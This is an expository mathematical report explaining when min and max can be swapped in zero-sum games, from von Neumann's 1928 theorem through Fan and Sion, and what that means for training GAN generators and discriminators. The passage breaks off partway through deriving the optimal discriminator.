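# The minimax theorem and adversarial training of generators and discriminators: when min and max can be swapped

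## Zero-sum games, the order of play and adversarial training

The minimax theorem is a result in game theory about two players with exactly opposed interests. It gives conditions under which best play leads to the same result whichever player must commit first. John von Neumann published the first version in 1928, and other mathematicians have since extended it to a much wider range of games. The theorem is relevant to machine learning because several training methods set two models against each other. One model produces images, actions or text, and the other scores that output. Training adjusts the scoring model to raise a number and the producing model to lower the same number.

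A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player gains exactly what the other loses. A single function V, the *payoff*, then describes both players' goals, since one wants V small and the other wants it large. Von Neumann's examples of games ranged from roulette and chess to almost any event with people acting in it, according to a list quoted in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001). For two players, he pictured the payoff as a number "being tugged at from two sides" and asked what would happen.

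### A generator and a discriminator

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the best-known pairing of this kind, the generative adversarial network or GAN. It has two neural networks. The *generator* G turns random noise into an output, for example a picture of a face. The *discriminator* D takes a picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture came from the training data and not from G. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Its objective is

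$$\min_G \max_D V(G,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Here x is a real example, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples, z is a vector of random noise from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and G(z) is the generator's output for that noise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many draws, and log is the natural logarithm. Both terms are at most zero. The left-hand term is high when D gives real pictures a number near 1, and the right-hand term is high when D gives generated pictures a number near 0.

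Suppose the discriminator D gives every real picture 0.9 and every generated one 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, about −0.33. If the generator improves until the same discriminator gives its pictures 0.7, V falls to log 0.9 + log 0.3, about −1.31. If the discriminator instead gives every picture 1/2, V is log 1/2 + log 1/2, about −1.39, whatever the generator does.

In the formula, the minimum over G stands outside the maximum over D, so G is fixed first and D may then be the best possible discriminator against that G. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the same arrangement as minimisation in an outer loop and maximisation in an inner one. Writing the maximum outside would give a different problem, in which D is fixed first and G is chosen against it. Variety does not help the generator in that case, because it lowers V most by turning all noise into whichever picture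 D scores highest. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of something close to this in practice, when the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator and maps too many values of z to the same x.

In practice, training follows neither order exactly. Optimising D fully for each G would take too much computation, so the 2014 algorithm alternates k steps on D with one step on G (k = 1 in the experiments). Early in training, D can reject generated pictures so confidently that G gets almost no gradient to learn from. The paper therefore recommends that G maximise log D(G(z)) at this stage instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). This gives G a stronger gradient, but the two players' payoffs no longer add up to zero, so a theorem about a single V no longer strictly applies to the game the networks play.

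In other methods the generator is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action or token in each situation, and a learned cost or reward function can replace the discriminator. Below, the generator or policy always minimises V and the discriminator maximises it. Much of the mathematical literature lists the maximiser first, so this report exchanges the roles in formulas taken from it.

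### Who commits first

The small game of matching pennies shows why the order of play can matter. A producer chooses heads or tails, and a judge guesses which. The judge scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, with the usual payoffs shifted so that none is negative.

| Payoff V | Judge guesses heads | Judge guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Producer shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Producer shows tails | 0 | 1 |

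Each row or column is a *pure strategy*, a single definite choice. A *best response* is an optimal strategy against a given strategy of the opponent. For example, the judge's best response to heads is to guess heads.

If the producer commits first and the judge sees the choice, the judge always guesses correctly, so the payoff is 1 whatever the producer chooses. This is the *min-max value*, the payoff when the minimiser commits first and the maximiser responds. If the judge commits first, the producer shows the other face and the payoff is 0. This is the *max-min value*, the payoff when the maximiser commits first.

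That the min-max value is the larger of the two is no accident of this game. Write g for any strategy of the minimiser and d for any strategy of the maximiser. The proof takes three lines:

1. For any particular g′ and d′, $\min_g V(g,d') \le V(g',d') \le \max_d V(g',d)$.
2. The left end depends only on d′ and the right end only on g′, so the inequality between them survives any choice of the two.
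3. Taking the d′ that makes the left end largest and the g′ that makes the right end smallest gives $\max_d \min_g V(g,d) \le \min_g \max_d V(g,d)$.

The argument assumes nothing about V or the sets of strategies. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, proves the result in a slightly more general form, replacing the minimum and maximum with the infimum (greatest lower bound) and supremum (least upper bound), which make sense even when no strategy reaches them. The result means that going second never hurts, because the second player can adapt to what the first player did. The University of Michigan course notes *Minimax theorems* call it surprising that in many problems going second brings no advantage either.

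*Minimax equality* holds when the two values are equal. The *minimax gap* is min-max minus max-min. In the coin game with pure strategies, the gap is 1, the largest possible with these payoffs. Karlin and Peres (2015) remark in *Game Theory, Alive* that without randomness the inequality is usually strict.

### Mixed strategies

Kjeldsen recounts that von Neumann first supposed that one player knew the other's choice, although the rules forbid it, and arrived at the max-min and min-max values. He then saw that the two need not be equal. To get around this, he let each player choose probabilities and draw the move from an urn.

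A *mixed strategy* is such a probability distribution over pure strategies, and V becomes the expected payoff. Let the producer show heads with probability p and the judge guess heads with probability q. The guess is right when both say heads or both say tails, so

$$V(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If the producer commits to p, the judge's best response is to guess the likelier face, for a payoff of max(p, 1 − p). The producer minimizes this payoff at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. If the judge commits to q, the producer shows the face that the judge names less often, for a payoff of min(q, 1 − q). The judge maximizes this payoff at q = 1/2, where it also equals 1/2, so there is no longer a gap between the two values.

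Here, the player who commits first reveals the probability but not the outcome of the draw. A judge who saw the outcome would still score 1 every time.

The best probabilities can be unequal. In an example from Karlin and Peres, a player hides either one gold coin in the left hand or two in the right, and an opponent picks a hand and keeps what is in it. With pure strategies, the hider can limit the loss to one coin, but the chooser cannot guarantee any gain. With mixed strategies, both players should choose the left hand with probability 2/3. The hider then limits the expected loss to 2/3 of a coin, and the chooser guarantees an expected gain of the same amount.

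Whether a generator is a pure or mixed strategy depends on what counts as a single choice. If a choice is one picture, a generator that turns noise into varied pictures is already a mixed strategy. If a choice is one setting of a network's weights, the same generator is a pure strategy, however random its output, and a mixed strategy would pick one of several networks at random before producing anything. These are two different games, and minimax equality in one does not establish whether it holds in the other.

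### Saddle points

Equal values are a statement about two numbers. A *saddle point* is a pair of strategies, g\* and d\*, from which neither player can gain by changing alone:

$$V(g^*,d) \le V(g^*,d^*) \le V(g,d^*) \quad \text{for all } g \text{ and } d.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, this means that each strategy is a best response to the other. The coin game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in every cell of the table one player would rather have chosen differently. With mixed strategies, p = q = 1/2 is an equilibrium.

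A saddle point exists exactly when the two values are equal and each player has a strategy that attains its own outer optimum. The outer optimum is the minimum over g in min-max and the maximum over d in max-min. The proof, which Calder gives in full, runs in both directions. Start from a saddle point. Then

$$\min_g\max_d V \le \max_d V(g^*,d) = V(g^*,d^*) = \min_g V(g,d^*) \le \max_d\min_g V.$$

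The max-min value can never exceed the min-max value, so everything in this chain is equal. Hence g\* attains the outer minimum and d\* the outer maximum. For the converse, suppose the values are equal, g\* attains the outer minimum and d\* the outer maximum. Then

$$\max_d\min_g V = \min_g V(g,d^*) \le V(g^*,d^*) \le \max_d V(g^*,d) = \min_g\max_d V.$$

The two ends are equal by assumption, so again nothing in between can differ, and that is the definition of a saddle point.

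If the optimum is not attained, a game can have equal minimax and maximin values but no saddle point. For example, let the minimiser choose any number g ≥ 0, and let V = 1/(1 + g) whatever the maximiser does. Both values are 0 (as infimum and supremum), but no g brings V to 0, because a larger g always gives a smaller V.

The proof also shows that if the values are equal, any strategy attaining the outer minimum forms a saddle point with any strategy attaining the outer maximum. A strategy that is only a best response need not form one. For example, against a judge who guesses heads half the time, a producer who always shows heads gets 1/2, the same as mixing would give. But if the judge can respond to that producer, the payoff rises to 1.

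The *duality gap* of a pair measures this exposure. For a given generator g and discriminator d it is

$$\max_{d'} V(g,d') - \min_{g'} V(g',d),$$

the best payoff any discriminator could reach against g minus the lowest any generator could reach against d. For the producer who always shows heads and the judge who guesses evenly, it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. At a saddle point it is zero, and only there. The minimax gap, by contrast, belongs to the game and not to any pair, and no pair can have a duality gap smaller than it. If the minimax gap is positive, no amount of training will find a saddle point, since there is none.

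### Convex and compact

Theorems that guarantee equality ask for two kinds of good behaviour, convexity and compactness, along with some form of continuity.

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not. The probabilities from 0 to 1 form a convex set, while the two faces of a coin, treated as separate points, do not. Calder gives an example in which only one player's set is not convex. The minimiser picks any number y between −1 and 1, the maximiser picks x as either −1 or 1, and the payoff is xy. The maximiser gets −1 by going first and 0 by going second. If x can also be any number between −1 and 1, the maximiser gets 0 in either order.

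A function is *convex* if the straight line joining any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. It is *concave* if that line never runs above the graph, as with a dome. A payoff is *convex-concave* when it is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example x² − y² + xy, where the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y. In the coin game, mixing strategies makes the expected payoff a straight-line function of p when q is fixed, and of q when p is fixed. Mixing helps so much because a straight line is both convex and concave, which makes the expected payoff convex-concave.

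In finite dimensions, a set is *compact* if it is closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its own edge and does not extend to infinity. A continuous function on a compact set attains its largest and smallest values, a fact that von Neumann used in his 1928 proof. In the game with payoff 1/(1 + g), the minimiser could not attain the optimum because its set was unbounded.

### Equality, attainment and training

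For a generator and a discriminator this leaves three questions, and a yes to one does not carry over to the next.

Whether the two values are equal depends on the payoff and on what the players may choose from. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that the payoff of a typical GAN is not convex-concave in the networks' weights, so the classical minimax theorem does not apply directly. The values may still be equal, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Showing that they are equal requires a different argument, for instance one that lets the players choose whole distributions.

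A single pair of networks may not attain those values. An equal mixture of two generators' outputs is a valid distribution, but one network of the same size may not be able to produce it. The setting may also fail to be *realizable*, which requires that some available generator reproduce the data distribution exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues did their analysis over all distributions and conceded that "the proofs do not apply" to networks with a limited family of outputs. They relied instead on how well such networks perform in practice.

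The usual method of training by small gradient steps can fail to reach a saddle point even when one exists. Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a course chapter on GANs, gives the example of the payoff xy, where x and y can be any real numbers. This payoff is convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). When both players update at once, each along its own gradient, the pair (x, y) moves around that point and never settles on it.

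## What the minimax theorems require

All minimax theorems conclude that the max-min value equals the min-max value, which it can never exceed. They differ in the games they cover. The oldest covers every game with finitely many pure strategies, as long as players may randomize among them. Later theorems extend the result to infinite strategy sets and other kinds of payoff functions.

### Finite games

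Let the minimiser have m pure strategies and the maximiser n, and let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff when the minimiser plays the i-th and the maximiser the j-th. Write p for the minimiser's list of probabilities and q for the maximiser's. The expected payoff is

$$V(p,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_i\,a_{ij}\,q_j .$$

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that for every such table of numbers

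$$\min_p\max_q V(p,q)=\max_q\min_p V(p,q),$$

and that each player has a mixed strategy that attains this value.

A short modern proof uses a *hyperplane*, a flat surface that divides a space in two, as a line divides a plane. If two convex sets in a finite-dimensional space share no point, some hyperplane separates them.

1. Describe each mixed strategy p by the list of its expected payoffs against the maximiser's n pure strategies. Each list is a point in n-dimensional space. Mixing two strategies mixes their lists, so the set C of all lists is convex.
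2. Let v be the min-max value. Against any p the maximiser has a pure reply worth at least v, so every list in C has an entry of at least v. Hence C shares no point with the set L of lists whose entries are all below v. L is convex too.
3. Some hyperplane therefore separates them. In other words, there are numbers $q_1,\dots,q_n$, not all zero, and a number c with $q\cdot u\le c\le q\cdot w$ for every u in L and every w in C. Here $q\cdot u$ means $q_1u_1+\dots+q_nu_n$.
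4. No $q_j$ is negative. The entries of u can lie as far below zero as one likes, and a negative $q_j$ would then push $q\cdot u$ above c. Dividing the $q_j$ and c by the sum of the $q_j$ turns the $q_j$ into probabilities.
5. Points of L come as close as one likes to (v, …, v), where $q\cdot u$ would equal v. So c is at least v, and $q\cdot w\ge v$ for every w in C.

Since $q\cdot w$ is the expected payoff of p against q, a maximiser who commits to q gets at least v whatever the minimiser does. The max-min value is therefore at least v, and it cannot exceed v.

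In the coin game the two lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and C is the segment between them. L is the region where both entries are below 1/2. The line $u_1+u_2=1$ separates C from L, and its coefficients, scaled to sum to one, are the judge's best probabilities, 1/2 and 1/2. Without mixing, C would contain only the two end points and v would be 1, so L would be the region where both entries are below 1. No line could then separate C from L, because the midpoint between the end points would lie in L.

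Linear programming gives the same result and a way to compute it. The minimiser looks for the smallest number t such that some p keeps the payoff at or below t against each of the maximiser's pure strategies. This is a linear programme, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a dual, a second linear programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual is the maximiser's problem of finding the largest s that some q guarantees against each of the minimiser's pure strategies. Whitty solves a small card game this way in an entry for the website *Theorem of the Day*, and uses duality to show that the two values are equal.

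Neither argument is in the original paper. Kjeldsen found no system of linear inequalities there, and argues that von Neumann recognised the theorem's connection to linear inequalities only gradually between 1928 and 1944. In a 1953 dispute with von Neumann, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that the minimax theorem was not such an important result, since it followed easily from theorems on linear inequalities known before 1928. Another proof lets two players learn from repeated play, and it also serves as a training method.

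### The wider theorem of 1928

Kjeldsen shows that von Neumann proved the 1928 theorem for continuous payoffs with a property weaker than being concave in one choice and convex in the other. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, also state it in this form. But later accounts usually present it as a result about expected payoffs, which are linear in each player's probabilities. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, states it that way and suggests that M. Shiffman was the first to treat concave-convex payoffs.

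The weaker property is now called *quasi-convexity*. A function is quasi-convex if, for every level c, the points where it is at most c form a convex set. Equivalently, its value at any point between two others is at most the larger of their values. For example, √|x| is quasi-convex because it falls until 0 and rises after it, but it is not convex, because each side is concave. A function is *quasi-concave* if its negative is quasi-convex.

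In von Neumann's general theorem, each player chooses a point with non-negative coordinates whose sum is at most 1. The payoff is continuous, quasi-convex in the minimiser's choice and quasi-concave in the maximiser's. His proof swaps the maximum and the minimum one coordinate at a time, which reduces the problem to two players who each pick a number from an interval. The opponent's best responses to any fixed number form an interval, and the first player's best responses to those responses form a second interval. Because the payoff is continuous, the second interval cannot jump from one side of the starting number to the other as that number varies, so some starting number lies in its own second interval. That number and the opponent's response that leads back to it are a saddle point.

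The extra generality is less useful for training than it looks, because a training objective is nearly always an average over examples. Sums of convex functions are always convex, but Yu (2021) warns in *Minimax*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, that sums of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. For instance, √|x| and √|x − 1| are both quasi-convex, but their sum is 1 at x = 0 and at x = 1 and about 1.41 halfway between, so it is not quasi-convex.

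### Infinitely many strategies

The finite theorem does not apply when a pure strategy is a picture whose brightness values can be any numbers between 0 and 1, because there are infinitely many such pictures. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) covers this case. Each player's set of pure strategies must be compact and *Hausdorff*, a mild condition under which any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The payoff must be continuous in both choices together. The min-max and max-min values are then equal in mixed strategies, and each player has an optimal mixed strategy.

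The theorem holds for a payoff V of any shape, because mixing makes the expected payoff linear in each player's distribution. However, the solution is in mixed strategies. If a pure strategy is one setting of a network's weights, the theorem guarantees an optimal distribution over networks but nothing about any single network.

Closed and bounded sets are compact in finite dimensions, but not always in infinite dimensions. In general, a set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it includes finitely many that also cover it. Whether a set of strategies is compact depends on the *topology*, the rule for which strategies count as close together. Glicksberg used a weak topology, in which two distributions are close if continuous functions have nearly the same average under both. For example, the distribution with all its probability at 1/k approaches the one with all its probability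 at 0 as k grows. In this topology, the set of distributions over a compact set is compact, and the expected value of a continuous payoff changes continuously with the players' distributions.

The proof uses an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Kakutani showed that if a map sends each point of a compact convex set to a nonempty convex subset of that set, and satisfies a closedness condition, then some point lies in its own image. Glicksberg extended this result from finite-dimensional spaces to a large class of infinite-dimensional ones. He then applied it to the map that sends each pair of mixed strategies to the set of pairs of best responses to it. A fixed point of this map is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, which in a zero-sum game is a saddle point.

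### One compact side

Ky Fan (1952), in *Minimax Theorems*, a report with the same title as Fan's journal note of 1953, dropped two further requirements. Only one player's set needs to be compact, and neither set needs lines between its points. Fan could do without lines because his notion of convexity refers to payoffs alone. For any two of the minimiser's strategies, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and any weight t between 0 and 1, there must be an available $g_0$ with

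$$V(g_0,d)\le t\,V(g_1,d)+(1-t)\,V(g_2,d)\quad\text{for all } d.$$

So $g_0$ only has to do at least as well as the mixture of $g_1$ and $g_2$ against every $d$, and need not be the mixture itself. The maximiser's set must satisfy the same condition with the players' roles swapped.

Fan also replaced continuity with half of it. A function is *lower semicontinuous* if its value at a limit is never above the limit of the values that lead to it, so that at a jump it takes the lower value. *Upper semicontinuous* is the reverse. Fan's theorem then states that if the minimiser's set is compact and Hausdorff, V is lower semicontinuous in g for every d, and the two convexity conditions hold, then

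$$\min_g\sup_d V(g,d)=\sup_d\min_g V(g,d).$$

The maximiser's set can be any set at all, without a topology.

The proof uses each hypothesis in a separate step. It starts with any number α below the min-max value and, for each d, takes the set of strategies g that keep the payoff at or below α. Semicontinuity makes each of these sets closed. No g belongs to all of them, since such a g would make the min-max value at most α. By compactness, finitely many of the sets have no g in common, so there is a finite list of d's such that, for every g, at least one d on the list gives a payoff above α. The convexity conditions then let Fan replace two d's on the list with one, and repeat this until a single d gives a payoff above α against every g. The max-min value is therefore at least α for every α below the min-max value.

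Sion joined this line of work to another. Fan and, before him, H. Kneser needed convexity but only semicontinuity in one variable. H. Nikaidô had managed with quasi-convexity, as von Neumann had, but needed continuity in each variable. Sion's theorem asks for the weaker condition on both counts. In the present convention (Sion's first variable maximises), its hypotheses are:

- Both sets of strategies are convex, in spaces where addition and scaling are continuous, and at least one of the sets is compact.
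- For every fixed d, V is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in g.
- For every fixed g, V is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in d.

Then $\inf_g\sup_d V=\sup_d\inf_g V$. Sion proved this using a result about open sets that cover a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The usual methods don't work under these hypotheses, because applying a fixed-point theorem requires continuity and separating sets by a hyperplane requires convexity.

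Fan's theorem is not a special case of Sion's, because a payoff can satisfy Fan's version of convexity without satisfying Sion's quasi-convexity. The reverse is also possible.

In a simple example from Yu, min and max can be swapped even though only one player's set of choices is compact. The minimiser chooses any real number w, the maximiser chooses z between −1 and 1, and the payoff is wz. If the minimiser goes first, the maximiser can make the payoff |w|, so the minimiser chooses w = 0. If the maximiser goes first, it must choose z = 0, because any other z lets the minimiser push the payoff down without limit. The value is 0 in either order. This case matters in imitation learning, where the set of possible cost functions can be unbounded.

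Yu's version of the theorem does not always need a compact set. It is enough to have a finite list of the maximiser's strategies such that, for any given level, the minimiser's choices that keep the payoff below that level against every strategy on the list form a compact set. A payoff that is strongly convex in w, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, meets this condition on any closed set in finite dimensions. A quadratic penalty on the size of w can therefore replace a bound on w, provided that the rest of the payoff is convex in w.

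The two values are also equal in mixed strategies if one player has finitely many pure strategies, for any real-valued payoff and however many pure strategies the opponent has. This is a theorem of Abraham Wald, which Kindler and Trost derive from their own results.

### Games without convexity or compactness

Suppose the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is V = (x − y)². Both sets of choices are convex and compact, and V is continuous. If the minimiser commits first, the safest choice is x = 1/2, and the maximiser gets 1/4 by answering 0 or 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies y and the payoff is 0. The two values differ because V is convex in y, while the theorems need it to be concave or at least quasi-concave in y.

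Now let the maximiser choose 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against any x the expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2,$$

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The gap is gone, and only one player had to mix. The minimiser would gain nothing by doing so. V is convex in x, so the average of two choices of x does at least as well as a mixture of them.

Even with mixed strategies, min and max cannot be swapped in a game where each player names a whole number and the larger number wins. Let V be 1 if the maximiser's number is larger, 0 if it is smaller and 1/2 for a tie. If the minimiser commits to a probability for each whole number, these probabilities sum to one, so for any small ε there is a number N that the minimiser exceeds with probability less than ε. A maximiser who knows the probabilities can name N + 1 and win with probability above 1 − ε. The min-max value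 is therefore 1, and by the same argument the max-min value is 0. The swap fails because the sets of mixed strategies are not compact, since probability can shift to ever larger numbers without converging to a probability distribution. The convexity conditions still hold because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities.

Either of two changes to this game lets min and max be swapped. Kindler and Trost, who discuss the game in pure strategies with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, add infinity as a number that either player may name. Both players then name it, and neither can gain by changing. The other change is to cap one player's number. If the maximiser may not go above 100, the minimiser names 101 and the payoff is 0 whoever chooses first.

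### Jumps in the payoff

A jump in the payoff can create a gap between the min-max and max-min values even when every other hypothesis holds. Sion gives an example in which the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if x = 0 and y < 1/2, or if x = 1 and y ≥ 1/2. Otherwise it is 1. A minimiser who goes second can always get 0, and a maximiser who goes second can always get 1. The payoff is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in x, and quasi-concave in y. Only upper semicontinuity in y fails, and only at x = 1, where the payoff is 1 for every y below 1/2 but drops to 0 at y = 1/2.

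In that game the players can close the gap by mixing. The minimiser only has to guess which half y lies in, as in the coin game, and both values become 1/2. Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 in which even mixing fails. Again x and y lie between 0 and 1, and

$$V(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x<y \text{ or } x>y+\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } x=y \text{ or } x=y+\tfrac12,\\ -1 & \text{if } y<x<y+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

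*All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) describes the game as a contest over two battlefields. Each player has one unit of force to split between the fields, and the larger force wins each field. The minimiser also has half a unit fixed on the second field. x and y are the forces that the players send to the first field. (Most authors write x for the maximiser's number.) The maximiser scores 1 for each field won and −1 for each field lost, and 1 is added to the total.

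*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) gives both values. A maximiser who commits first does best by playing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, which guarantees a payoff of 1/3, the max-min value. A minimiser who commits first does best by playing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which keeps the payoff at or below 3/7, the min-max value. The gap between the two values is 2/21, or about 0.1.

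The trouble is easiest to see when the minimiser plays x = 1. The maximiser gets 1 for any y just below 1/2, 0 at exactly 1/2 and −1 just above. The best choice is to be as close as possible to 1/2 from below, which no distribution over numbers can represent. If the payoff on the two lines x = y and x = y + 1/2 were 1 instead of 0, V would be upper semicontinuous, and Fan's theorem with the roles exchanged would give the game a value. Glicksberg's 1952 paper assumes a continuous payoff, although reference works often credit him with this semicontinuous case.

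One way to give the game equilibria is to widen the definition of a mixed strategy. *All Games Have Equilibria* allows probabilities that add up over finitely many separate sets but not over infinitely many. A player can then place probability "just below 1/2" without placing it on any number. But Aspect and Ewerhart point out that if both players use such strategies, the expected payoff can depend on whose choice is averaged over first.

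A digital model has only finitely many settings, so the finite theorem applies and the game has a value. If the payoff has jumps, however, that value may depend on how the designer handled the ties. Aspect and Ewerhart showed this by restricting both players to n + 1 equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. For every even n from 4 upwards, the value is 2/5, which lies between the infinite game's two values, 1/3 and 3/7. For odd n from 5 upwards, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the line x = y + 1/2 disappears from the grid. If the payoff rule stays as it is, the value is 3/7. Three ways of putting the line back give 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2, the last of which is outside the range between the infinite game's values. A finer grid does not remove these differences, because in each case the value is the same for every n.

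### Optimal strategies and the limits of the theorems

The min-max and max-min values can be equal without both players having an optimal strategy, as in the game with payoff 1/(1 + g). The theorems differ in which optimal strategies they guarantee.

| Theorem | Sets of strategies | Payoff | Who has an optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann, finite games | Mixtures of finitely many choices | Any table of numbers | Both players |
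| von Neumann, general form | Simplices | Continuous, quasi-convex in g, quasi-concave in d | Both players |
| Glicksberg | Mixtures over compact Hausdorff sets | Continuous | Both players |
| Fan | Minimiser's compact and Hausdorff, maximiser's arbitrary | Lower semicontinuous in g, convex-concave in Fan's sense | The minimiser |
| Sion | Both convex, at least one compact | Semicontinuous, quasi-convex in g, quasi-concave in d | Any player whose set is compact |

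The last column follows from semicontinuity. If a payoff is lower semicontinuous in g, so is its worst case over d, and a lower semicontinuous function attains its minimum on a compact set. A player whose strategy set is not compact may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value, which is often enough for training.

The hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary, so equality can hold even when all of them fail. Suppose the payoff is h(g) + k(d), where h and k are any bounded functions. Each player's best choice is then independent of the other's, and both values equal the lowest value of h plus the highest value of k. This requires no convexity, continuity or compactness. *Continuity of Equilibria for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games with Noncompact Action Sets* (2016) proves equality under conditions that allow unbounded payoffs and noncompact sets. It also notes that a game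 on the unit square can have no value even if its payoff is bounded and measurable, the least needed to compute an average.

Fan found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient when both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in the right direction for each player. For any finite lists $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of strategies, there must be a $g_0$ and a $d_0$ with

$$V(g_0,d_k)\le V(g_i,d_0)\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } k.$$

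The condition is necessary because at a saddle point the left side is at most the value of the game and the right side is at least that value, so the saddle point can serve as $g_0$ and $d_0$ for every list. In practice the condition is hard to check directly, because it covers all finite lists.

Kindler and Trost prove another kind of converse, that any game with a saddle point satisfies hypotheses like Sion's if one may choose freely which strategies count as lying between two others. But their construction starts from the saddle point, so it does not help find one.

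To prove that a game's min-max and max-min values differ, one has to find a lower bound on the min-max value that is greater than an upper bound on the max-min value. One can prove that they are equal without a minimax theorem by finding a single pair of strategies with a duality gap of zero.

### A checklist for training objectives

1. Is there a single payoff V that one model minimises and the other maximises? If the models train on different losses that do not sum to zero, these theorems do not apply.
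2. What is one choice for each player: an output, a whole distribution, a setting of the weights, or a mixture of several networks? The answer must match the models that training actually uses.
3. Are both sets of choices convex? If not, can the players mix, or does Fan's weaker condition hold?
4. With the discriminator fixed, is V convex in the generator's choice? With the generator fixed, is V concave in the discriminator's? Quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity will also do for Sion's theorem, but one has to check them for the whole average and not for each example.
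5. Is at least one set compact, and in which topology? Bounded outputs, bounded weights in finite dimensions and a finite vocabulary with a length limit all help. A strongly convex penalty may replace a bound.
6. Is V semicontinuous in the same topology? Thresholds, ties and logarithms of zero are the places to look.
7. Which player has a compact set, and so certainly has an optimal strategy?
8. If a condition fails, can one compute or bound the two values directly?

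The requirements behind the fifth and sixth questions can conflict. The paper *Stopping games in continuous time* gives an example from games in which each player decides when to stop a random process. Mixing makes the expected payoff linear in each player's strategy, but without strong assumptions the payoff is not continuous in the topology that makes the strategy set compact. In 2002, Touzi and Vieille studied such games by applying Sion's theorem to a restricted game.

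A recent image-generation method shows the checklist at work. Farnia, Goli and Gohari (2026), in *Imaginative Generative AI*, look for a distribution Q that stays close to a reference distribution but has more variety. They turn the reward for variety into a maximum over matrices Θ, which gives a game with payoff

$$\mathcal D(Q;P_{\text{ref}})-\lambda(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_{X\sim Q}\big[\phi(X)^\top\Theta\,\phi(X)\big]-\lambda\log\operatorname{Tr}\big(e^{-\Theta}\big).$$

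The minimiser chooses a distribution Q, and the maximiser chooses a matrix Θ. The first term measures the distance of Q from the reference. The vector φ(X) describes a picture X, λ sets the weight on variety, ε is a small smoothing constant and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With Θ fixed, the middle term is linear in Q, so the payoff is convex in Q whenever the distance is. With Q fixed, the middle term is linear in Θ and the last term is concave. The matrices form a closed convex set, which is compact because they have a fixed finite size and bounded entries. Farnia and colleagues conclude that the minimum and maximum can be swapped if the available distributions form a convex set. The set of all distributions is convex, but the set that one network can produce by varying its weights generally is not, so this result does not guarantee the swap for a single network.

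## The generator and discriminator objective over all distributions

The objective of the 2014 GAN meets the conditions of the minimax theorems if the generator may choose any distribution of outputs and the discriminator any function. The generator's network affects the payoff only through the distribution of its outputs. Write $p_g$ for that distribution, so that

$$V(p_g,D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

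Suppose for now that there are finitely many possible outputs. The generator then chooses a list of probabilities, and the set of all such lists is convex and compact. The discriminator chooses a score strictly between 0 and 1 for each output. The set of all such choices is also convex, but it is not compact because scores of 0 and 1 are excluded. For a fixed D, each output x adds $p_g(x)$ times the constant log(1 − D(x)), so V is linear in $p_g$. For a fixed $p_g$, V is a weighted sum of concave functions of the scores, so it is concave in D. V is also continuous. Fan's and Sion's theorems require only one of the two sets to be compact, so the min-max and max-min values are equal.

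The discriminator's set excludes 0 and 1 to avoid the logarithm of zero. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, note that V can be infinite at those endpoints, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply directly. They use Fan's theorem instead.

Neither player would gain by mixing, because a mixture of generators is itself a distribution and V is concave in D.

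### The optimal discriminator and the value

Goodfellow and colleagues find the best discriminator against a fixed generator one output at a time. Each score D(x) appears only in the term

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

Write a for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, b for $p_g(x)$ and y for D(x). The derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) is zero at y = a/(a + b), and since the term is concave this is its maximum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

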